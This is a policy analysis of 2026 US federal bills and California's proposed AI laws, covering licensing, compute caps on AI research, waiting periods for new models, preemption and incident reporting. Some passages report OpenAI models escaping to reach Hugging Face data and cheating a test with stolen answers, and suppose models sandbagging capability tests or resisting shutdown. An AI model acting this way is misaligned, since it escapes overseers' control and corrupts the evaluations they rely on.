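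Banking regulators have tried this arrangement, with federal examiners working full time inside the largest American banks. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives while dozens of examiners were there. The bank had not told them everything about the trades, and they had not followed up on the warning signs they did see. Evaluators at AI companies would therefore need a right to see any record without asking for it by name. Rotating them between companies every year or two would make them less likely to become too friendly with the staff, though they would lose some of their knowledge of the company's systems with each move.

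### Licenses

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff announced on December 3, 2026, would create a licensing system for advanced models. According to Hashim and colleagues, independent verification organizations would evaluate a model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve it. These organizations are licensed private auditors, which the FRONTIER Act also uses.

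| Proposal | Who tests | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Department of Energy | The developer's failure to take part |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Still in dispute | A government decision that the model is unsafe |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Government and independent experts | No audit confirming that the model meets federal standards |
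| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Secretary |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent verification organizations | No license |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Independent verification organizations | A government decision that the model is dangerous |

A developer that needs a license cannot release a model until the government approves it, but if the government has only a power to block, the developer can go ahead unless officials act. Companies planning a large merger, for example, notify the government, wait 30 days, and may then complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or go to court. The maker of a new drug has to wait for approval, however long it takes. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting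 it, and by then an AI developer might have replaced the model it applied to release.

Delay would hurt a small company more than a large one. At its past rate of spending, about $56 million a month, Alder would spend roughly $170 million during a three-month review before earning any revenue. Cedar could rely on revenue from its existing models. The review would also keep the new model from customers who need it, which matters especially if the model is good at finding security flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

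Congress could limit delays by setting a deadline. For example, the regulator might have 45 days to approve a model, refuse it or give written reasons for taking longer. It would be harder to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic approval would let an understaffed office accidentally let a dangerous model through, but if the model were refused automatically, the office could keep it off the market by ignoring the application. A sensible compromise would be to allow the release unless the evaluator had reported a serious problem.

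The regulator would also need to decide when an updated model requires a new license. Developers change their models often, and most changes are minor, but a few weeks of additional reinforcement learning can add a dangerous skill. A developer could license a weak version and improve it afterward if updates needed no approval, but the regulator would soon have a backlog if it had to approve every one. Another short round of tests could show which updates need a full review.

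Approving models before release would require far more staff than CAISI has. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it what LawAI calls an "expanded, quasi-regulatory role", but would not have asked it to approve each release. A licensing office would probably need more than the $100 million a year in that draft. Application fees could supply the money, since 40 applications a year at $5 million each would raise $200 million. Each fee would be small compared with the $140 million cost of a 10^26-operation training run, but Congress would have to ensure that the office did not approve models to protect its fee income.

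OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzes, includes a federal version of the state laws and a stronger CAISI. By then, developers already faced an approval system less formal than licensing.

### What the executive branch already does

In June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which set up a voluntary federal testing program.

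In practice, the government seems to have more control than the word "voluntary" suggests. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the MONITOR Act as formalizing the administration's current approach. Both favor stronger legislation, but the export controls on Anthropic's models in June make the description plausible, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its main products for weeks has good reason to accept a request to delay a release.

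Officials can act quickly under an informal system and adapt it to unforeseen dangers. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare for them, and it has no decision to appeal if an official simply asks it to hold a model back. The public can't tell whether the official acted out of concern about pathogens or to protect a rival company's profits. ARI argues for a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment. A licensing law could provide that procedure, so it might burden developers already in the informal system less than it first appears.

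The administration has since gone beyond testing. In the first week of December, the Super Intelligence Force set a December 31 deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors, which leaves them about four weeks. The July FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers it covers at least a year. There is no licensing system for AI auditors yet, so a company in a hurry could choose a lenient one. The audits will also do little unless someone decides what the auditor must examine, who sees the results and what happens if they are bad.

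A future administration could abandon the testing program and the auditor requirement as easily as President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. Companies are unlikely to build an expensive compliance department around rules that may not last, so even a sympathetic president has a reason to want a statute.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model, making it an open-weight model, no order can recall the copies, and the developer can't monitor their use or repair their safeguards. Apart from an emergency order issued before publication, approval before release is therefore the only rule covered so far that could keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation.

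For the same reason, a model might deserve approval for one kind of release and not another. Suppose Cedar's model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but a filter on Cedar's servers blocks such answers. The model might pass a test if customers can reach it only through those servers. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the filter and, with a little further training, remove its tendency to refuse. Testers should examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, because some people will use it that way.

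This stricter test would keep some useful models closed. Universities and small companies rely on open weights because they can study and modify them without paying for access or sending private data to a competitor. Cantwell's framework addresses this conflict by calling for specialized standards for open-source models, intended to reduce catastrophic misuse and give developers clear guidance. Under one such standard, a developer could omit dangerous material from the training data, so that the model would have little dangerous information to provide if someone removed its safeguards.

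An American rule would not stop a foreign company from publishing its weights. DeepSeek released R1's weights from China, and Americans could download them within minutes. Congress could bar American cloud companies from offering an unapproved foreign model to customers, which would limit commercial use, but it could do little about a criminal with a private copy. Critics can fairly say that strict rules at home would put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage without removing the danger. The size of that problem depends on how capable the foreign models are. If they lag the best American models by several months, the rule still gives defenders some time to prepare.

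### Limits on the speed of progress

Testing and licensing apply to one model at a time. A company whose models passed every test could still improve them so quickly that neither its staff nor the government understood the latest one. This concern has grown as AI systems have done more of the work of building their successors. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments will have to pass laws in 2027 that set the limits of safe AI development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

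Hashim calls the SAFE draft the first bill to address this directly. It would let CAISI require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

Lawmakers care about capabilities, but a limit on their growth would be difficult to measure. Suppose CAISI allowed a model's score on a test of research skill to rise by 10 points a year. The company could train its next model to do badly on the test, or the model might reach the maximum score, after which the test would not show further progress. Computing power is much easier to measure, and a company can plan for a limit on it, but the limit, like a compute threshold, loosens as methods improve.

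A company could also easily meet a requirement for human oversight without meaningful review. If AI agents proposed 10,000 experiments a day and one employee clicked "approve" on each, a human would have overseen them all, but in an eight-hour day the employee would have less than three seconds for each one. CAISI would have to specify something more demanding, perhaps that a person who understands an experiment must approve any change to how the company trains its largest models.

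### California's computing cap

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill relies on measures of computing power. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply two limits to "very large frontier developers" from April 1, 2027. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including computing and staff, in the past 12 months.

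The bill's first limit would cap the share of its computing power that the company could use for that research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Suppose it is 40%, and Cedar has 100,000 identical chips and uses 60,000 for research and 40,000 to serve customers. Cedar would have to move 20,000 chips from research to customer service, safety work or something else the bill allows.

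A percentage cap doesn't limit the total amount of research computing, however. If Cedar's supply of chips doubled every year, it would have 150,000 after about seven months, and 40% of those is 60,000, its original amount for research. After that, its research computing would grow as fast as before, but stay about seven months behind where it would have been without the cap. To slow the growth, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

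The cap would be hardest on a company that only does research. Cedar can sell the use of its other chips to customers. Alder has no customers, so if it spent enough to be covered, it might have to leave 60% of its chips idle or rent them to someone else. The rule would then favor companies with large businesses, including some that are much further ahead. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the California bills a gift to the leading companies, but replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the main restrictions apply only to frontier developers. That reply is right about startups too small to be covered, but it doesn't answer the objection for a company like Alder, and a lower spending threshold would cover more such companies.

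Lifland and colleagues warn that the bill bases the percentage on operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose half of Cedar's chips do research at 40% of their rated speed, and the other half answer customers' questions at 10%. If Cedar estimates operations from rated speed, research accounts for 50%. If it counts the operations the chips actually perform, research accounts for 80%. Cedar would naturally choose the first method, so the state should require every developer to use the same one.

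### A waiting period for new models

The bill's second limit is a delay before a company may use a new model to do AI research. For a set time after the last change to the model's weights, the company could train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

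The length is also blank. If it were 90 days and Cedar finished a model on April 1, its researchers could start using it on June 30. A chain of models in which each one helps build the next could then advance only about four times a year, however quickly the models worked. The delay would have little effect on a company that releases a model every six months, but it could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself within weeks. The cap would have most of its effect immediately, so Lifland and colleagues think the two limits work well together.

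At least one company, Anthropic, has tried a version of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. If Anthropic can do this without much trouble, that would weaken the argument that a waiting period is unworkable, but it would not show that a wait of several months is workable.

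The boundary between evaluating a model and using it would cause disputes. Cedar has to give a model AI research tasks to learn whether it can do them. If the model discovered a better training method during the evaluation, Cedar's researchers could not use the discovery for 90 days, but they would still know about it. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but may need to be more specific before the state could enforce it.

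Their larger worry is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with a new model just below that threshold, which may already be better than the older, larger models it could use under a delay of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which makes their criticism of its central provisions somewhat more credible. They think the bill could gain a year or so under quite optimistic assumptions.

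### Enforcement and movement of work

Covered companies would have to publish regular reports on how they divide their computing power, what their models can do, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the reports as monthly and subject to independent verification. But Lifland and colleagues point out that verification would not begin until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no power of its own to audit a company before then.

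The maximum penalty for each violation would be the greater of $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue a day. That percentage has been left blank too. At 0.1%, Cedar's maximum would be $20 million a day per violation, which it could not treat as an ordinary expense.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also restrict the pace of AI development in other ways or require a minimum share of computing to be used for reducing risk. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. The office is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, and it would need staff who can distinguish training runs from customer requests. AB 1 would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply some of those staff.

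The April start date is ambitious. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. To meet the April date, SB 27 would have to pass in under three months as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

A developer could escape a limit on research by moving abroad more easily than it could escape a rule about release. If it wants American customers, it needs American approval wherever it trains its models, so moving its headquarters would gain it little. Research is not tied to the market in this way, so Cedar could keep selling in California while an unaffiliated laboratory in Singapore ran experiments and sold it the results. Lifland and colleagues raise a domestic version of this problem. Cedar may serve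 its newest model to customers during the waiting period, so a startup could use the model for AI research, and the startup's discoveries might reach Cedar.

Counting research that a company pays others to do would address the most obvious ways of avoiding a limit. It would not stop leading researchers from moving to a country with no limits, but they would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive, conspicuous and subject to American export controls. A federal limit would be harder to avoid than California's, and an agreement among several countries would be harder still.

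Some employees of the affected companies still want the bills, though they spoke for themselves and not for their employers. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports AB 1 and SB 27, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. The OpenAI employee known as Roon likes AB 1 but worries about using a fraction of computing power as the measure in SB 27.

California's SB 11, introduced the same day, is even stricter and would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium doesn't require calculating a percentage, as a cap does, but it needs a more precise definition of what has to stop. Programmers at these companies already use AI to write much of their code, so a ban on any AI contribution to the next model would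 halt nearly all their work, while a ban on research with no human involvement might halt none of it.

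## Whether federal triggers would replace state ones

California can require incident reports or limit AI research only as long as Congress allows it. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call both effects preemption.

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling stops states from adding requirements, as federal meat inspection law does for how inspected slaughterhouses operate. A federal AI law could therefore create useful new triggers and still reduce protection overall, if it set a ceiling below what states require now or would have required later.

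### From a ban on state laws to a federal floor

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Bullock writes that the ban would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and a similar attempt through the annual defense bill also failed, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection but sees continuing pressure to centralize authority.

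Some of that pressure came from the executive branch. An executive order can't preempt state law without authority from Congress, so the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the task force's first success. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act. The department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that. Colorado has since replaced the law with a milder one. Because the state agreed to the pause, the case is weak evidence of how a contested challenge would end.

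The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have imposed federal duties in exchange for preemption. For three years after enactment, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary (2026) presents this as a compromise on scope and timing. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

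Bullock thinks the draft would have preempted much more state law. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and courts have usually interpreted similar language by asking what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively dictated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if developers could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

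The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules on child safety, the use of AI and their own purchases. But the House text dropped the three-year limit, which would make preemption permanent.

The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, though Stan noted in September that nobody had published its text. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review.

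By December, three proposals had moved to a federal floor, a minimum standard that lets states keep stronger laws. In a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor", and Maloy, its Republican co-sponsor, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

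If Congress wants a federal law to set only a minimum that states can exceed, the law needs clear wording. Even if it doesn't mention the states, a court may decide that it leaves no room for state law or that a particular state rule obstructs it. If the MONITOR Act passed without protecting state law, and a federal regulator licensed a model that California then tried to shut down, the developer could argue that a state may not forbid what the federal government has approved.

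### What would happen to a California incident report

The effect of each version is easiest to see in SB 53's requirement to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

| Proposal | Approach to state law | California's incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Three-year ceiling on regulating model development | Probably suspended, then enforceable again |
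| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent ceiling on three subjects | Ends; the state attorney general may receive federal reports |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Probably ends |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Floor | Continues alongside a federal report |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Continues, at least where it is stronger |
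| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Continues, at least where it is stronger |

The June entry reads "probably" because the draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment and exempted "post-deployment activities". If someone stole a model that was already deployed, California could argue that reporting the theft had nothing to do with development. The sponsors plainly meant to displace the state's reporting requirement, but the draft did not do so clearly.

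The July bill explicitly covers incident reporting, but it is unclear whether it would displace SB 53's reporting rule, which has been in force since January 2026. The bill forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new" obligations. California could argue that an obligation older than the federal law isn't new. A developer could respond by citing the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which lists SB 53 among the laws the clause is aimed at. Deleting "new" would settle the question in the developer's favor, and adding a date could settle it either way.

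The July exchange would improve on California's rule for some incidents, because the federal report covers thefts that hurt nobody and is due sooner. California's attorney general could also sue a developer that failed to file it. However, California could no longer broaden its own definition after an event that SB 53 did not cover, such as the July escape of OpenAI's models.

The Senate draft could have the opposite result. The reported terms don't mention incident reports. If the final text overrode SB 53 and had no reporting rule of its own, Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, might not have to tell any government about a stolen model.

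If federal law set a floor and let states keep stronger rules, Cedar would file twice unless California accepted the federal report as a substitute. "Stronger" may need a definition, because a state rule could be stronger in asking an extra question but weaker in setting a later deadline.

### What the July bill would leave to California

The July bill's preemption clause covers "an AI model", while the federal duties cover only frontier models. The best model from Birch, the invented company, falls between the federal compute threshold and the lower one reported for California's AB 1. The July bill would therefore stop California from requiring Birch to publish safety information, hire an outside auditor or report incidents, and it would not impose those duties itself.

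The mismatch may also affect ordinary products. The clause covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include the failure of a safety mitigation. A state might be unable to require developers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises the same worry about laws that protect patients and consumers. Replacing "an AI model" with "a frontier model" would remove most of the problem.

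Some state powers would survive. The clause does not mention emergency shutdowns, and section 8, which limits how federal officials may stop a model, does not bind states, so California could probably still enact AB 1's shutdown power. It could also cap research computing under SB 27, but the bill's public reports and independent verification would be vulnerable to preemption because they concern catastrophic risk. Without them, California might have no good way to check compliance with the cap.

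The July clause covers what a developer discloses and what outsiders assess, but not tests that a developer runs on its own model. On a literal reading, California could use AB 1's testing rule to order Birch to test a model for catastrophic risk, but could not order it to tell anyone the results. The state could still ask for the results when it bought the model, since the federal bill lets states set conditions for their own purchases.

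There would also be a gap between state and federal rules, because the preemption clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on March 1, 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its safety framework rule against Cedar, but Cedar's federal framework would not be due until March 1, 2028. The licensed verifiers would probably start work even later.

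### If a court strikes down the federal duties

A company might argue that a federal safety framework forces it to speak. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, although courts are more tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts.

A case about children's privacy shows how such a challenge might go. California had required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and how they would reduce the risk. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the part of an order that blocked this requirement, because companies would have had to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer writing a safety framework has to say how it judges catastrophic risk, which is open to a similar objection. An incident report is easier to defend because it mostly records what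 happened and when.

Severability is the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one part. Courts generally keep as much of the statute as they can. In a later round of the privacy case, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking the valid parts of the law because NetChoice, the trade association that sued, had not shown that it would likely prove the legislature would have rejected those parts without the invalid one.

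The July bill has no severability clause, but a federal court that struck down one part would still normally try to preserve the rest. Section 9, which displaces state law, does not compel anyone to speak, so the First Amendment objection would not apply to it. A court could therefore strike down the federal duty to publish a framework but leave in force the ban on state framework requirements, so that neither the federal government nor the states could require one.

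California could reasonably reply that Congress would not have displaced state law without putting federal rules in its place, since the sponsors' summary says that section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". A judge who accepted that argument would strike down section 9 too, at least for frameworks. But California would have to win that lawsuit before it could enforce its law again.

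Even if California recovered its authority, SB 53's framework rule might not stand. If the federal rule failed on First Amendment grounds, California's similar rule would probably fail too, because a state can't compel speech that Congress can't compel. But if section 9 survived, California would lose the chance to try something else, such as a shorter, purely factual disclosure.

Congress could fix this problem and the gap in timing by adding one sentence to the bill, saying that it displaces a state duty only while a matching federal duty is in force. SB 53's framework rule would then apply until Cedar's federal framework was due, and California's authority would return if a court struck down the federal rule.

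### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption want to avoid different rules in every state. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for the June draft. TechNet, which represents technology executives, called the draft a constructive starting point and wants a federal framework for evaluating national security risks.

The savings would be small at first, since the three state laws are similar, but would grow if more states acted. If 20 states each required a separate audit costing $1 million a year, the $20 million total would be 0.1% of Cedar's revenue but about 3% of the annual spending of Alder, the invented company with no sales. Conflicting rules could be worse than duplicate ones. For example, one state might require a developer to publish security details that another required it to keep secret. Another argument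 for replacing state triggers is that a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a California law can affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators.

Bullock makes the best case for federal expertise, arguing that advanced AI may soon create serious national security problems that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to handle. An agency can't build that competence in a few months, so it should start now. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a demanding audit program for technology companies in other states, whereas the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complicated rules.

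That is a strong argument for a federal law, but the law wouldn't have to preempt state ones. The Commerce Department could build the same expertise while California kept its own incident reports. The argument for preemption must rest on the cost of complying with several laws, or on the votes that preemption might attract in Congress.

Defenders of state authority point out that the states have acted and Congress has not. A state can try a rule on a smaller scale, as Illinois is doing with audits, and others can copy it or learn from its mistakes. Bullock's main objection to the June draft was that it would block laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and legislators more willing to act. If Congress failed to update its law, a framework designed for the models of 2026 would apply to much more capable ones.

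The federal replacement may also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposed framework specified preemption much more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the framework depended on. A statute can have the same imbalance, because Congress can preempt a state law in one sentence, while a working system of licensed auditors takes years to build. An administration that disliked the federal rules could also enforce them weakly while state laws stayed preempted. The July bill reduces that risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, but it doesn't let them fill gaps in the rules.

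### Who changed position

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause would have blocked even light state rules on transparency and evaluation. In August it called the July bill "the best proposal (so far)". *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives this account and attributes the group's shift to the bill's narrower preemption clause. Trahan's office has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the clause did become narrower, and the change addresses the group's stated objection.

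Bullock also preferred the July bill to the June draft. He thought the June draft would do more harm than good, but said that overriding only state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports would be "a very reasonable compromise". The July bill came close to that, and he praised it highly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation changed its position less. It had warned that federal moratoriums would endanger state laws unless Congress enacted a national framework with similar benefits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). In June 2026 its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. In July, Carson welcomed the revisions but objected to three terms that Congress could change: preemption would start at once, might spread beyond catastrophic risk and would never expire.

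Americans for Responsible Innovation still hesitated because, as it argued in its August proposal, no existing law or pending proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and all three leading developers had retreated from or worked around their own commitments. Verifiers under the July bill would judge whether those practices are adequate, but the bill doesn't clearly require developers to follow the verifiers' advice.

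According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Congress should not let disagreement over preempting state laws block a federal law that is otherwise needed.

Trahan has changed position more than any other sponsor, from accepting a broad ceiling in June to proposing a floor by December. The change may lose Republican votes. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before Trahan agreed. Obernolte does not sponsor the revised bill. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that a floor can attract at least one Republican, but a bill that sets one would also need the signature of a president whose executive order described state AI laws as "onerous".

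## Should obligations wait for an incident?

Much of the argument over these bills is about when obligations should begin. Compute thresholds and size tests impose duties before anything has gone wrong, while incident-based triggers impose them afterward. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), an article on designing AI laws, lists seven choices that lawmakers face, starting with whether to prevent harms or respond to them.

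### Three positions

Some people want government to act, through lawsuits or new laws, only after AI has caused demonstrated harm. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation", which *Radical Optionality* describes as enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until "we understand the marginal risk", according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which criticizes this approach. Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. A May commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI systems to people, who could all commit crimes but are punished only if they do, rather than imprisoned as a precaution.

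Liability can also make a company more careful before anyone is hurt. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that frontier developers should be strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The law already holds people who use dynamite or keep tigers to this standard. LawAI adds that liability works even when people disagree about how likely or severe the risks are.

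Liability is weakest for near misses. Suppose an escaped model causes $5 million in damage but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm was about $10 billion, but an ordinary lawsuit would recover only $5 million. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes closing this gap with punitive damages in cases where a much larger disaster was possible.

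Another approach is to write rules now that tighten automatically when a defined incident occurs. American stock exchanges, for example, usually halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index drops 7% in a day. Similarly, some AI companies promise in their safety frameworks to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. None of the main federal proposals would tighten rules automatically after an incident.

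The three state laws and most of the federal bills impose at least some duties before an incident occurs. Representative Peters, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to act "before this technology outruns us", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bullock's concern that federal expertise takes time to build is also an argument for starting early.

Not everyone fits neatly into one of these groups. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer said that disclosure mandates can backfire, but suggested focusing more narrowly on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Someone who opposes licensing might therefore accept a short list of events that developers must report.

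### What an incident changes under current bills

Under the state laws and the July bill, an incident automatically triggers a report and little else. The July bill does give private verifiers 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but only the very largest developers must have a verifier.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to tightening obligations after an incident, because the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only once a covered incident has occurred, though the Secretary doesn't have to issue one. The House text also tells the Secretary to consider whether to require companies to be able to respond in graduated steps, such as slowing a model down, turning off one capability, suspending the model, or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps would depend on the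 severity and immediacy of the risk, and they could begin on credible evidence that an incident might happen.

### Would early rules misjudge the risk?

People who want to delay new obligations until an incident occurs must believe that waiting leads to better rules and is reasonably safe. Those beliefs depend on four premises: early rules will misjudge the risk, smaller incidents will precede a catastrophe, someone will notice and report them, and government can then act in time.

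There is good evidence that regulating AI before an incident is difficult. Compute thresholds are already a poor guide to what a model can do, and *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies without doing more harm than good. The Fortune commentary adds that general-purpose systems are hard to predict, so testing before release will miss harms that emerge in use.

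Rules written after an incident can misjudge the risk too. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint, and the next year Congress set strict limits on lead in children's products. In their hurry, lawmakers focused on the toy scandal and overlooked what else the law would cover, including ordinary children's books and small off-road vehicles. Congress had to exempt both in 2011.

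Waiting also produces little evidence by itself, since developers hold most of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that governments that want evidence should start with rules that generate it. According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, California took this approach in SB 53 and began by requiring companies to disclose what they know, because acting too soon may entrench ineffective rules and delaying may leave the public exposed.

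The premise is therefore a stronger argument against some early rules than others. If California required a useless incident report, developers would lose a few hours of work, whereas a badly designed licensing system could keep useful models off the market for months.

### Would smaller incidents come first?

The events of 2026 fit this premise fairly well for escapes and hacking. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that escaped in July reached some internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, which found no evidence of changes to its public models or software. The failure was serious but did limited damage, which is what someone waiting for a warning would hope for.

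Biological weapons are different because thousands of failed attempts to get a recipe from a chatbot would look like ordinary refused requests. People outside the company might not notice any attempt until one succeeded, and by then a contagious pathogen could be spreading.

A small incident is also a useful warning of a larger one only if both have the same cause. A bank that loses money because an AI agent misread an invoice learns little about whether a model would resist shutdown. And incidents may not get worse gradually. If a new model is much better at hacking than the last one, its first escape could do far more damage than any earlier model's escape.

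### Would anyone report them?

In a review of other industries, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Mandatory reporting of AI incidents is recent, and as of July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

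Mandatory reporting systems miss incidents too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian health portal. The article partly blames uncertainty about what the EU rule covers.

California's definition has a similar problem, because the July escape probably fell outside it. LawAI thought that trying to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers might count as deception, but doubted that the escape met the category's other requirements.

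### An illustration of the odds

A simple model shows how the premises about smaller incidents and reporting work together. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that events are independent. Suppose each serious event has a 5% chance of being catastrophic. The probability that the first three all stop short of catastrophe is:

0.95^3 ≈ 86%

Suppose also that officials receive a report of each event with a probability of 30%. The probability that they hear about at least one of the three is:

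1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

There is about a 56% chance that none of the first three events is a catastrophe and at least one is reported. In the other 44% of cases, either at least one of the three is a catastrophe or none is reported.

| Probability of a report for each event | At least one report in three events | At least one report and no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 23% |
| 30% | 66% | 56% |
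| 60% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 86% |

Doubling the reporting rate from 30% to 60% raises the chance of a useful warning from 56% to 80%. Raising the rate from 60% to 90% adds only about five percentage points. Even full reporting can't raise the chance above 86%, because reports don't make the events themselves less dangerous.

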